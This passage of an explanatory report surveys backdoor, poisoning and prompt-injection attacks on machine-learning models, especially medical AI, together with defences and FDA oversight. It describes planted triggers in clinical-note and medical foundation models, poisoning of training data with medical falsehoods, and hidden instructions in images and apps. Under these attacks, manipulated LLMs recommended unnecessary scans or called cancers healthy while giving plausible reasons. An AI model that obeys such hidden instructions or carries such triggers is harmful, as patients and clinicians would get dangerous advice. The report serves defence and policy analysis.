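The answer is correct, and a saboteur who had corrupted the program's answer to 17 + 25 would not have changed it, because the user never asked the program for that sum. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

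The defender replaces the suspicious input with several random ones that each look like an ordinary case, then combines the model's answers. The attacker cannot have corrupted the model's answers on many ordinary cases, because the model would then have failed its accuracy test. The defender needs only the model's answers and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model.

The proofs apply only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. They cover quantities that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and yes-or-no answers that are close to certain simple functions, including shallow decision trees. Addition follows such a pattern, but the relation between the pixels of a scan and a diagnosis may not. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real systems.

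Randomised smoothing also needs no detection, but it gives weaker protection against backdoors because all the noisy copies of an input lie close to the original, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's behaviour on all inputs in that area. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker changes each input, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can plan a larger change.

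### Removal by retraining and pruning

Defenders usually try to repair the model. They may fine-tune it on clean data, hoping to remove its response to the trigger. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning. A method called selective amnesia first trains the model on random labels to erase both the normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small clean dataset.

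Høyheim and colleagues removed their backdoor without retraining the network. After identifying the suspicious feature, they compared the paths through the network for records with and without the trigger. They then cut the feature's connections along the trigger's paths. They report that this eliminated the backdoor without worsening results on normal traffic. However, their network had only about 10,500 weights, and they knew which records contained the trigger.

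TrojAI measured removal with a score that also counts the damage to the model:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the original accuracy kept)

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a 2024 round on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time. Accuracy was 71% on the poisoned models and 51% on the clean ones, so pruning did considerable harm to models that had no trigger. A more elaborate method, which corrects the network's activations as the network runs, cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Its developers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them poisoned, and few operators could obtain such a set.

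Language models proved harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the top entry left triggers working 66% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the example program NIST gave teams as a template. Another entry reduced the rate to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing.

Fine-tuning can fail completely against an attacker who prepares for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and does not change under ordinary gradient training. A user would see no improvement however long the training lasted, which might make them suspicious. With less extreme attacks, it is hard to know when to stop fine-tuning, because a defender can measure how often a trigger still works only if they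 know the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean.

### Weak tests of defences

Published success rates for defences often come from easy tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet collection of photographs.

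Most researchers tested defences against visible patches and mislabelled poisoned training data. They seldom tested them against clean-label poison, where the labels are correct, and almost never against an attacker who knew about the defence. Few papers reported how much time or memory a defence needed, so a hospital or bank could not tell whether it had the resources to run one.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. Defences that looked strong on simple data often did substantially worse on harder data or against stealthier attacks. Nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed act only after training, when a backdoor may already be in place. Fewer than 5% act before training, when a developer could still keep poisoned data out.

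### What an operator can do in any case

An operator can lower the risk without knowing whether a model has a backdoor. The most direct step is to check who trained the model, on what data, and whether the file is the one the developer released. An operator can also compare the network's structure with the published design, which would expose an added trigger detector such as the one Gu and colleagues sketched. These checks do not help if the developer is dishonest or someone inside the company tampers with training. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Limiting and logging access to training systems makes such tampering harder.

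Operators can filter inputs before the model acts on them. One TrojAI team blurred images slightly, because many triggers consist of fine detail, but blurring would do little against a trigger as large as a traffic cone. Another approach runs an input through the network several times, with random parts of the network switched off each time. If the model's confidence barely changes, the input may contain a trigger that dominates the answer. An attacker who knows which filter is used can design a trigger to evade it.

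Operators can keep monitoring a model after an input has passed the filter. If they save inputs and answers from normal operation, investigators can search them for a common pattern once something goes wrong. With enough examples of a known trigger, investigators can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to detect when the backdoor becomes active. The TrojAI evaluators built probes for 40 language models and reached a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was lower, at 0.865, when the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately after it.

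People can check some of the model's decisions at random. If the tax authority in the earlier example audits a random sample of the returns that the model approves, Eve's customers face the same chance of an audit as anyone else whose return is approved. The operator also needs a fallback in case it has to switch the model off, such as trained staff, fixed rules or a different model, though a replacement model trained on the same data could respond to the same trigger.

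## What has been shown against medical AI?

Adversarial examples work on medical images much as they do on everyday photographs. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, another detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third told melanomas from harmless moles. The researchers tried changes across the whole image that were too small to see, and a visible patch that works on any image.

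| Images submitted | Accuracy, eye | Accuracy, chest | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change made for another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch made for another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The researchers made the real-image patches from the images that the classifier had most confidently placed in the class they wanted. These patches did far less damage than the calculated ones, so covering part of the picture does not explain the attack. The transferred attacks were built on a model with the same design as the target, which made them more likely to work. Finlayson and colleagues thought a real attacker could often guess the design, since most successful medical image models came from a handful of public networks.

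### Why billing gives insiders a motive

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) described how doctors could use such attacks to defraud insurers. Many American doctors earn more when they perform more procedures, and insurers use automated checks to decide which claims to pay. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier confirms a melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit a picture of somebody else's melanoma, which the insurer could catch by checking that the picture matches the patient. The dermatologist could then make an invisible change to a picture of the patient's own mole so that the classifier labels it a melanoma. If specialists disagree about the mole, a human reviewer could not easily show that the classifier was wrong.

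Other parties have motives too. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery, and a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment in a trial.

The evidence for the motive comes from ordinary fraud. The *Science* article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and upcoding, or billing for a costlier service than the one performed, as rampant. None of this fraud required an attack on a model. For example, a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

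In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objected to treating physicians as attackers. He compared adversarial examples to the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and warned that the *Science* article's recommendations might do more harm than good. That article includes cases that fit his view. In one, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller adds phrases to the record to get past an insurer's risk score. A defence that stopped the dishonest dermatologist might also stop this doctor.

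Later researchers applied the argument to language models. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 1,200 patient notes. The attacker runs an app that passes a doctor's question to the model and adds a malicious instruction that the doctor never sees. One instruction made the model recommend a long list of unnecessary scans, which would benefit a clinic that profits from them. The published version, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, and gave plausible reasons for the wrong advice.

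### Medical falsehoods in training data

An attacker can also put false medical claims into the text a language model learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the health system where they work, they added AI-written misinformation to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. The most popular open benchmarks for medical language models failed to detect the poisoned models.

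One of the false articles was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a program that gathers training text would collect it.

This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the false claim. Testers could expose it by asking about that subject, but they would have to know which subject to check. Later training might also remove the false claim. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company over another.

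As a defence, the New York team checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. It works with any model because it needs only the model's answers. Its value to a hospital also depends on how many correct answers it flags, which that figure does not measure.

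An attacker who can edit the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights inserted false biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts. An attacker could share the edited model as if it were the original.

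### Backdoors in clinical notes

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in models that use notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They used 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing, all from MIMIC-III, a public set of American hospital records. Their example attack uses the letter pairs "mn" and "cf" as triggers, which a busy reader could mistake for abbreviations. They also trained some of the network's attention heads, the parts that set how much weight each word gets, to weight the trigger heavily.

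Lyu and colleagues tested four language models, and the trigger produced the wrong prediction 88% to 91% of the time. On ordinary notes, one model's AUC for telling patients who died from those who survived was 0.77 when clean and 0.76 when backdoored. The AUC of the other three models changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. They do not state how much of the training data they poisoned.

In one version of the attack, the trigger changed the prediction from "death" to "alive", and in another it changed "alive" to "death". Both succeeded 90.3% of the time, but the change to "death" is stronger evidence that the trigger worked. About 88% of the test patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88% of the time. The model with the "alive" trigger was right on only 89.5% of ordinary cases, so it may have missed many deaths even without the trigger. A model that seldom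 predicts death would be unlikely to predict it for 90% of survivors by mistake.

### Backdoors in medical foundation models

Many hospitals have too few labelled images to train a large model, but they can adapt a medical foundation model, which has already learned from a large collection of medical images and their descriptions. This kind of model classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a histopathology image of a tumour", and choosing the closest match. In prompt learning, the developer replaces the words before the class name with a few adjustable numbers and trains only those numbers.

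In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors planted in the prompt, a small set of numbers. The attacker trains the prompt and the trigger together, so that each suits the other. The trigger combines invisible noise, limited to 8/255 per colour value, with a visible patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom left corner. The researchers used 32 training images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or about three images in a two-class task.

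They tested four models, each on three of six collections of chest X-rays or tissue images. The table gives half of the twelve results. The repair in the last column is a defence that Khan and colleagues propose.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy, ordinary prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
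| MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% | 54.4% |
| PLIP, bowel cancer tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| QuiltNet, bowel cancer tissue | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% | 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

Accuracy on clean inputs usually did not drop much, but MedCLIP lost 11 points on the MIMIC X-rays, enough for a careful buyer to notice. The comparison is approximate because the figures for ordinary prompts come from an earlier paper.

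Prompts are small files that are easy to share, so Khan and colleagues also tested whether a backdoored prompt works on a different model. The success rate of backdoors made for MedCLIP fell by less than ten percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, PLIP and QuiltNet, the results depended on the images. On digestive tissue, the backdoor stayed almost fully effective, but accuracy on clean images fell substantially, so a hospital might reject the prompt after an ordinary accuracy test.

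The repair, called DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images. It minimises

(error on the clean images) − (distance between the new class descriptions and the suspect ones)

Subtracting the distance rewards the new prompt for moving away from the suspect one. DePLe usually worked better than blurring or compressing the images, and it often improved clean accuracy. But triggers still worked between 5.1% and 66.6% of the time, depending on the model and images. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain the 66.6%, because the repaired QuiltNet prompt correctly classified 96.2% of clean bowel tissue images. That prompt had never trained on the trigger, so the remaining effect probably comes from how the unmodified image network responds to the trigger, as with the inherent backdoors that Tao and colleagues found. Khan and colleagues have not yet tested the repair against an attacker who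 prepares for it.

### Searching for poisoned scans

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested whether a hospital could use two methods to find poisoned images in its training data. Activation clustering looks for a small separate group within each class. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction, since poisoned images tend to lie far out.

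Tamang put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on some of the pneumonia images in a set of 4,708 chest X-rays and labelled those images normal. He did the same with everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, labelling the altered images as one chosen class out of the dataset's ten. He averaged each result over five training runs.

| Images and poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success | AUC, spectral signatures | Poisoned images found by clustering |
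|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 86.2% | 99.9% | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 75.6% | 100% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| Photographs, 1% | 76.8% | 91.7% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| Photographs, 5% | 76.2% | 96.5% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| Photographs, 10% | 76.2% | 97.2% | 0.55 | 0% |

Accuracy on the X-rays was 86.6% without poisoning. The figure at 10% is low largely because one run scored 46.8%, and Tamang could not establish why.

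Clustering and spectral signatures both failed on the photographs at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor worked almost every time. Clustering probably failed because the program ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class, to avoid flagging natural divisions in clean data. The target class held 5,000 real examples and 5,000 poisoned ones, so the poisoned group was far above that limit. In the X-ray set, the poisoned group was below the limit, with 471 poisoned images and 1,214 normal ones, or 28% of the class. Tamang has no explanation for the failure of spectral signatures.

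The success on X-rays may therefore not carry over to a rare disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show the disease and an attacker relabels 30 marked scans of healthy patients as diseased. The poisoned scans then make up 37.5% of the 80 scans labeled diseased, and the program would probably ignore them. An attacker who wants healthy patients to receive an expensive treatment would target this kind of class.

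The test was also easy in other ways. The X-rays measured only 28 by 28 pixels, the trigger was a plain square, and the poisoned images had wrong labels. Prompt backdoors may be harder to find, since the trigger Khan and colleagues used did not gather the altered images into a single cluster.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Models that accept both images and text can mistake writing in a picture for an instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four such models images, including scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides, of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. They added an instruction to describe the organ but say that it looked healthy. They put this instruction either in the text that accompanied the image or in the image itself, in large letters, tiny letters or a colour close to the background.

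Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers missed rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tiny or faint letters worked about as well as large ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint letters were much less effective on the two Claude models. Even without an attack, the models missed too many cancers for a hospital to rely on them, although the researchers had chosen highly suspicious cases.

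The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and asking a second copy of the model to check the first answer for malicious content. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited significantly. The instruction to behave ethically cut the attack's success rate on that model from 64.8% to 27.8%.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies. The tasks included spotting bleeding and finding sponges left in the patient. A false message shown throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of four models, from 80% to 50%. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. Messages shown in only a few frames reduced accuracy less.

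The false message can be disguised. When Zhang and colleagues made it resemble the device information that surgical screens normally show, the accuracy of GPT-o4-mini-high on clips with visible bleeding fell from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with an obvious message. False messages could also cause false alarms, and Qwen 2.5-VL gave the right answer only 3% of the time when the message reported bleeding that was not there. All eight models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

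### Shortcuts that surface at a new hospital

A medical model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies a disease in the training data but is medically unrelated to it. Images contain many such patterns. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained models that predicted from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

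Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, traced one shortcut to the scanner. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue gives off. The researchers examined four scanners of the same make and model. Each left its own traces in the images, from causes such as broken sensors and differences in laser energy. After the researchers corrected the visible faults, a model could still tell two of the scanners apart perfectly. Its AUC was still 0.98 with squares of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

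They then trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. In one training set, the correlation between scanner and disease was 0.5. If half the patients have the disease and each scanner handles half of all patients, then three-quarters of one scanner's patients have it, compared with a quarter of the other's. This could easily happen if one scanner is in a vascular ward and the other is in a general clinic.

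The resulting model did well on test data with the same link between scanner and disease as its training data, and worse as the link weakened or reversed. It tended to label patients sick if they were scanned on one machine and healthy if they were scanned on the other. It correctly cleared healthy patients 50 percentage points more often on one scanner than on the other (95% interval 19 to 75). The gap in detecting sick patients was 31 points, but its 95% interval reached zero. A model trained without the link performed steadily on every test set.

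Bender and colleagues simulated a move to another hospital by changing the mix of patients and scanners, but did not test the model at a new site. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could get an excellent test score from a model that relies partly on recognising the scanner. The developer can check for this before release by comparing error rates across scanners.

MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that models may also use demographic clues as shortcuts when making diagnoses, which leads to wrong results for women, Black people and other groups.

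### Who could attack a clinical model?

Attacks are easiest when the attacker already handles the image. A clinic that takes its own pictures can alter them before sending them to an insurer. Outsiders have fewer opportunities, but Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside practices on unprotected discs. Many hospitals would also send images to an outside company that runs the model, and a malicious browser extension could alter those images. In surgery, Zhang and colleagues think the connection between the endoscope and the model is the most likely point of attack.

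An attacker could plant a backdoor by selling an adaptation service or sharing a prompt online, but to use it they would also have to get the trigger into a patient's image or notes. This would be hard for an outsider, but a supplier working with someone at a clinic could do it.

A doctor who looks at the scan would probably notice many of these attacks, because a large tumour is still visible whatever the model reports. The danger is greater if no doctor looks, as in an automated claims check, or if the doctor is tired and trusts the model. A doctor also cannot check a predicted risk of death by eye, and may not be sure enough about a borderline mole to disagree with the model.

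In March 2019, the *Science* article said that no advanced adversarial attack had yet been found in health care. The later attack studies described here were all experiments, and none reports a real attack on a clinical model. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, since a successful attack on a borderline case would look like an ordinary mistake. But fraudsters may have had little reason to try, because upcoding is easier and already pays.

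To detect tampering, Finlayson and colleagues proposed that the scanner or camera compute a hash of the image file as soon as it takes the picture. An investigator could later compare this with the hash of the file that the model received, which would expose any change made in between. But hospitals would need systems that store the hashes securely, and they are slow to replace software. As recently as 2013, most American hospitals still used a list of disease codes published in 1978. The hashes would also not reveal anything done before the picture was taken, such as sticking a patch on the lens or holding the camera at an angle that misleads the classifier.

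## How do medical device regulators check for these weaknesses?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating patients usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a medical device. An insurer's program that only checks claims probably does not meet that definition, so the FDA would not review the classifier in the melanoma billing example, even though billing gives clinics the clearest motive for an attack.

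By contrast, the FDA would review a company's program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and receives updates over the internet.

### What the manufacturer submits

The company would probably use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older product does not have to use AI, as long as it has the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of devices and the riskiest devices go through more demanding routes.

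Because the program connects to the internet, it also falls under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The section covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must design and maintain the device to provide reasonable assurance that it is secure, and supply patches. It must also give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and other software components.

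These duties suit ordinary software better than trained models. A bill of materials helps a hospital find out whether its device contains a compromised package, but it would not normally list the training data or the tools that the company used only during training. Patching a model often means retraining it, which can introduce new weaknesses.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, describes the evidence manufacturers should submit, including a threat model, a risk assessment and security test results. It also applies to devices that never connect to a network. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

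### What the FDA asks about attacks on AI

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) deals with attacks on models more directly. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, evasion, model theft and leaks of training data among the risks. Backdoors appear under the heading of model bias, as something an attacker could plant during training and later use to trigger biased behaviour.

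The FDA suggests that manufacturers guard against poisoning by authenticating and cleaning their data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes to detect changes. Hashes would not reveal that an X-ray was poisoned before the manufacturer received it. The agency also suggests strict input checks and adversarial training to counter evasion, and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any resulting loss of accuracy. None of the suggested controls involves searching a finished model for a trigger.

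Other parts of the draft don't mention attackers but could expose some dormant weaknesses. The FDA asks where a pretrained model came from and what data its developer used. It also asks about any differences between the version the company tested and the one it will release, which should prompt a careful company to retest after compressing a model. And it recommends comparing performance across hospitals and equipment, such as camera brands. A comparison by brand would have missed the shortcut that Bender and colleagues found, because their scanners were the same make and model.

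The draft is not yet in force, and even the final version will contain recommendations rather than legal duties. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the FDA had made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

FDA reviewers already seem to be asking such questions. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, on subjects such as data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products with no internet connection and a single USB port. The firm's impression is informed by its work advising companies on FDA matters, but it gives no figures.

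Hogan Lovells also summarises CR515:2025, a report by the medical technology standards body AAMI on the security of machine learning devices. The report, which the FDA has recognised, lists 15 types of threat across a model's life, including poisoning, evasion, tampering with a model's output, and compromised machine learning libraries. The list helps manufacturers build a threat model, but it doesn't ensure that they test for those threats well.

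### What fuzz testing can find

In the 2025 draft, the FDA asks for fuzz testing and penetration testing "at minimum", and for an explanation of why the tests suit the model's risks.

In fuzz testing, a program feeds a system large numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes, freezes and other faults. To test the X-ray software, the program might randomly change parts of a valid image file. One altered file might say the image has 10,000 rows when it has only 100. Software that uses this number without checking it could then read or overwrite memory it should not access, and an attacker might use the flaw to take control of the machine. Fuzz testing is good at finding buffer overflows and poor input checking, which Foundjem and colleagues found to be common in machine learning code.

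Fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or random inputs to see whether it fails, is poorly suited to finding adversarial examples. An X-ray altered to make the model misclassify it is still a valid file, so the software returns a wrong answer without crashing. Random changes to the pixels also affect the model's output much less than calculated ones.

Planted triggers are harder still to find this way. Suppose that a backdoor responds to a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner, and that each of the nine pixels must be in the brightest tenth of the range. An image with random pixels meets this condition with a probability of

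0.1⁹ = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

Even if a random image contained the trigger, the software would report "no collapsed lung", and a fuzzer that looks for crashes would record a pass.

### What penetration testing can find

Penetration testers imitate an attacker, within limits agreed with the manufacturer. They might try to enter the X-ray program through the hospital network, send it a false update, replace the model file, or alter an image on its way from the scanner. These tests matter because many attacks on medical models depend on such access.

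The testers' instructions affect whether they find weaknesses in the model itself. If they have its parameters and enough time, they can use gradient attacks to make adversarial examples and run trigger inversion to look for backdoors. If their contract covers only the network and the login page, they may never examine the model. The FDA's draft sets no minimum strength for the attacks and no pass mark, so two companies could both report a penetration test after doing very different amounts of work.

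The two tests would probably have these results:

| Weakness | Fuzz testing | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| Crash caused by a damaged file | Likely to find it | May find it |
| Adversarial examples | Very unlikely to find any | Will usually find some if testers attack the model |
| Inherent backdoor | Very unlikely to find it | May find it if testers search for triggers |
| Planted backdoor | Very unlikely to find it | May find it if testers search for triggers, but some are undetectable |
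| Backdoor activated by compression or compilation | Very unlikely to find it | May find it if testers search the version that hospitals will run |
| Poisoned training data | Will not find it | May show that outsiders could alter the data, but not that anyone has |
| Reliance on one scanner's traces | Will not find it | Will not normally find it |

A reviewer who is told only that a device passed a penetration test could learn more by asking what the testers knew, which attacks they tried, and whether they adapted those attacks to the model's defences.

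### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that changes its device substantially may need a new submission. It can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

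For example, the X-ray company might plan to retrain its model every six months on images from new hospitals, and to release each new version only if it detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a fixed test set. This test would catch a retraining that went badly wrong but not poison in the new images, because a backdoored model can still pass it. A safer plan would also require the company to check where new data came from and repeat the attack tests on every version.

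### What monitoring can miss

The FDA acknowledges in its 2025 draft that testing before release may not control every risk, because patients, diseases and input data change. It recommends that manufacturers watch for these changes and plan how to respond. However, it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device call for one. It also does not usually check compliance with its quality system rules during a 510(k) review, although those rules cover much of a manufacturer's risk management. All manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

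Monitoring works best when a problem affects many patients. Suppose that the X-ray program reads 100,000 images a month and gets 5% of them wrong, or about 5,000. By chance alone, the monthly number of mistakes would vary with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 69

If an attacker alters 20 images that the program would otherwise have read correctly, the total rises to about 5,020. Nobody could tell this increase from ordinary variation. The attacker would have to alter about 140 images a month to move the total by two standard deviations.

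The attack is much easier to detect if the company breaks its figures down by clinic. Suppose all 20 images came from one clinic that submits 200 a month. That clinic would normally have about 10 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 3, and would now have about 30. But this works only if somebody establishes the correct diagnosis for each image, which may take weeks or never happen. An attacker could also spread the images over many clinics.

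The FDA says users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated or when a device predicts what will happen to a patient. In the second case, the staff who see the prediction may not be the ones who later see the outcome. The intensive care models that Lyu and colleagues attacked made predictions of this kind.

### Generative AI devices

Testing is harder for a device that holds a conversation or writes free text. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* as conceding that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual sample testing.

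The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests, then have to perform well in clinical settings, and then face continued checks in use. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes ten areas the benchmarks would cover. One is whether a device stays within its intended role under adversarial prompting, prompt injection and emotional manipulation. A device can also fail this test by refusing too many legitimate requests. Another area is robustness to repeated runs, rewording, changes in input order, and long conversations.

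These proposals go further than the 2025 draft in naming specific hostile inputs to try. According to the law firm WSGR, they would also apply to the finished device, including its prompts and safeguards, and not just to the underlying language model. Testing the finished device could catch a tampered chat template if the device misbehaved on the test questions, but a template that activates only on a secret phrase would pass. None of the ten areas is devoted to planted triggers or poisoned training data.

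The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release captures only one version of a device while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The argument is strong for gradual changes, including unannounced updates by the supplier of the language model. It is weaker for targeted attacks. One proposed form of monitoring has independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. If they reviewed a random 1% of cases, the chance of including even one of 20 attacked cases would be

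1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

and the reviewer might still take that case for an ordinary mistake.

The discussion paper doesn't change any rules. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027. The outcome affects few products so far. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics cites UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation but relies on a fixed protocol underneath.

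### How little prospective evidence exists

Most AI devices reach the market without a registered trial that follows new patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Evidence | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
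| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome was patients' health, such as survival or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

The prospective share is even smaller than the figure in the first row. The researchers describe all 34 trials as prospective, but their breakdown classes four as retrospective, meaning those trials used existing records. That leaves 30, or 2.2%. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices and most of the attack studies on medical images, only three devices had a registered trial. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any patient subgroup.

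The count probably misses some trials, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries. Companies may also have given the agency unpublished evidence, and a device without a registered trial may still have been tested in other ways. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 68.6% of the devices reported an analysis of existing clinical data and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial. The other 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to older products.

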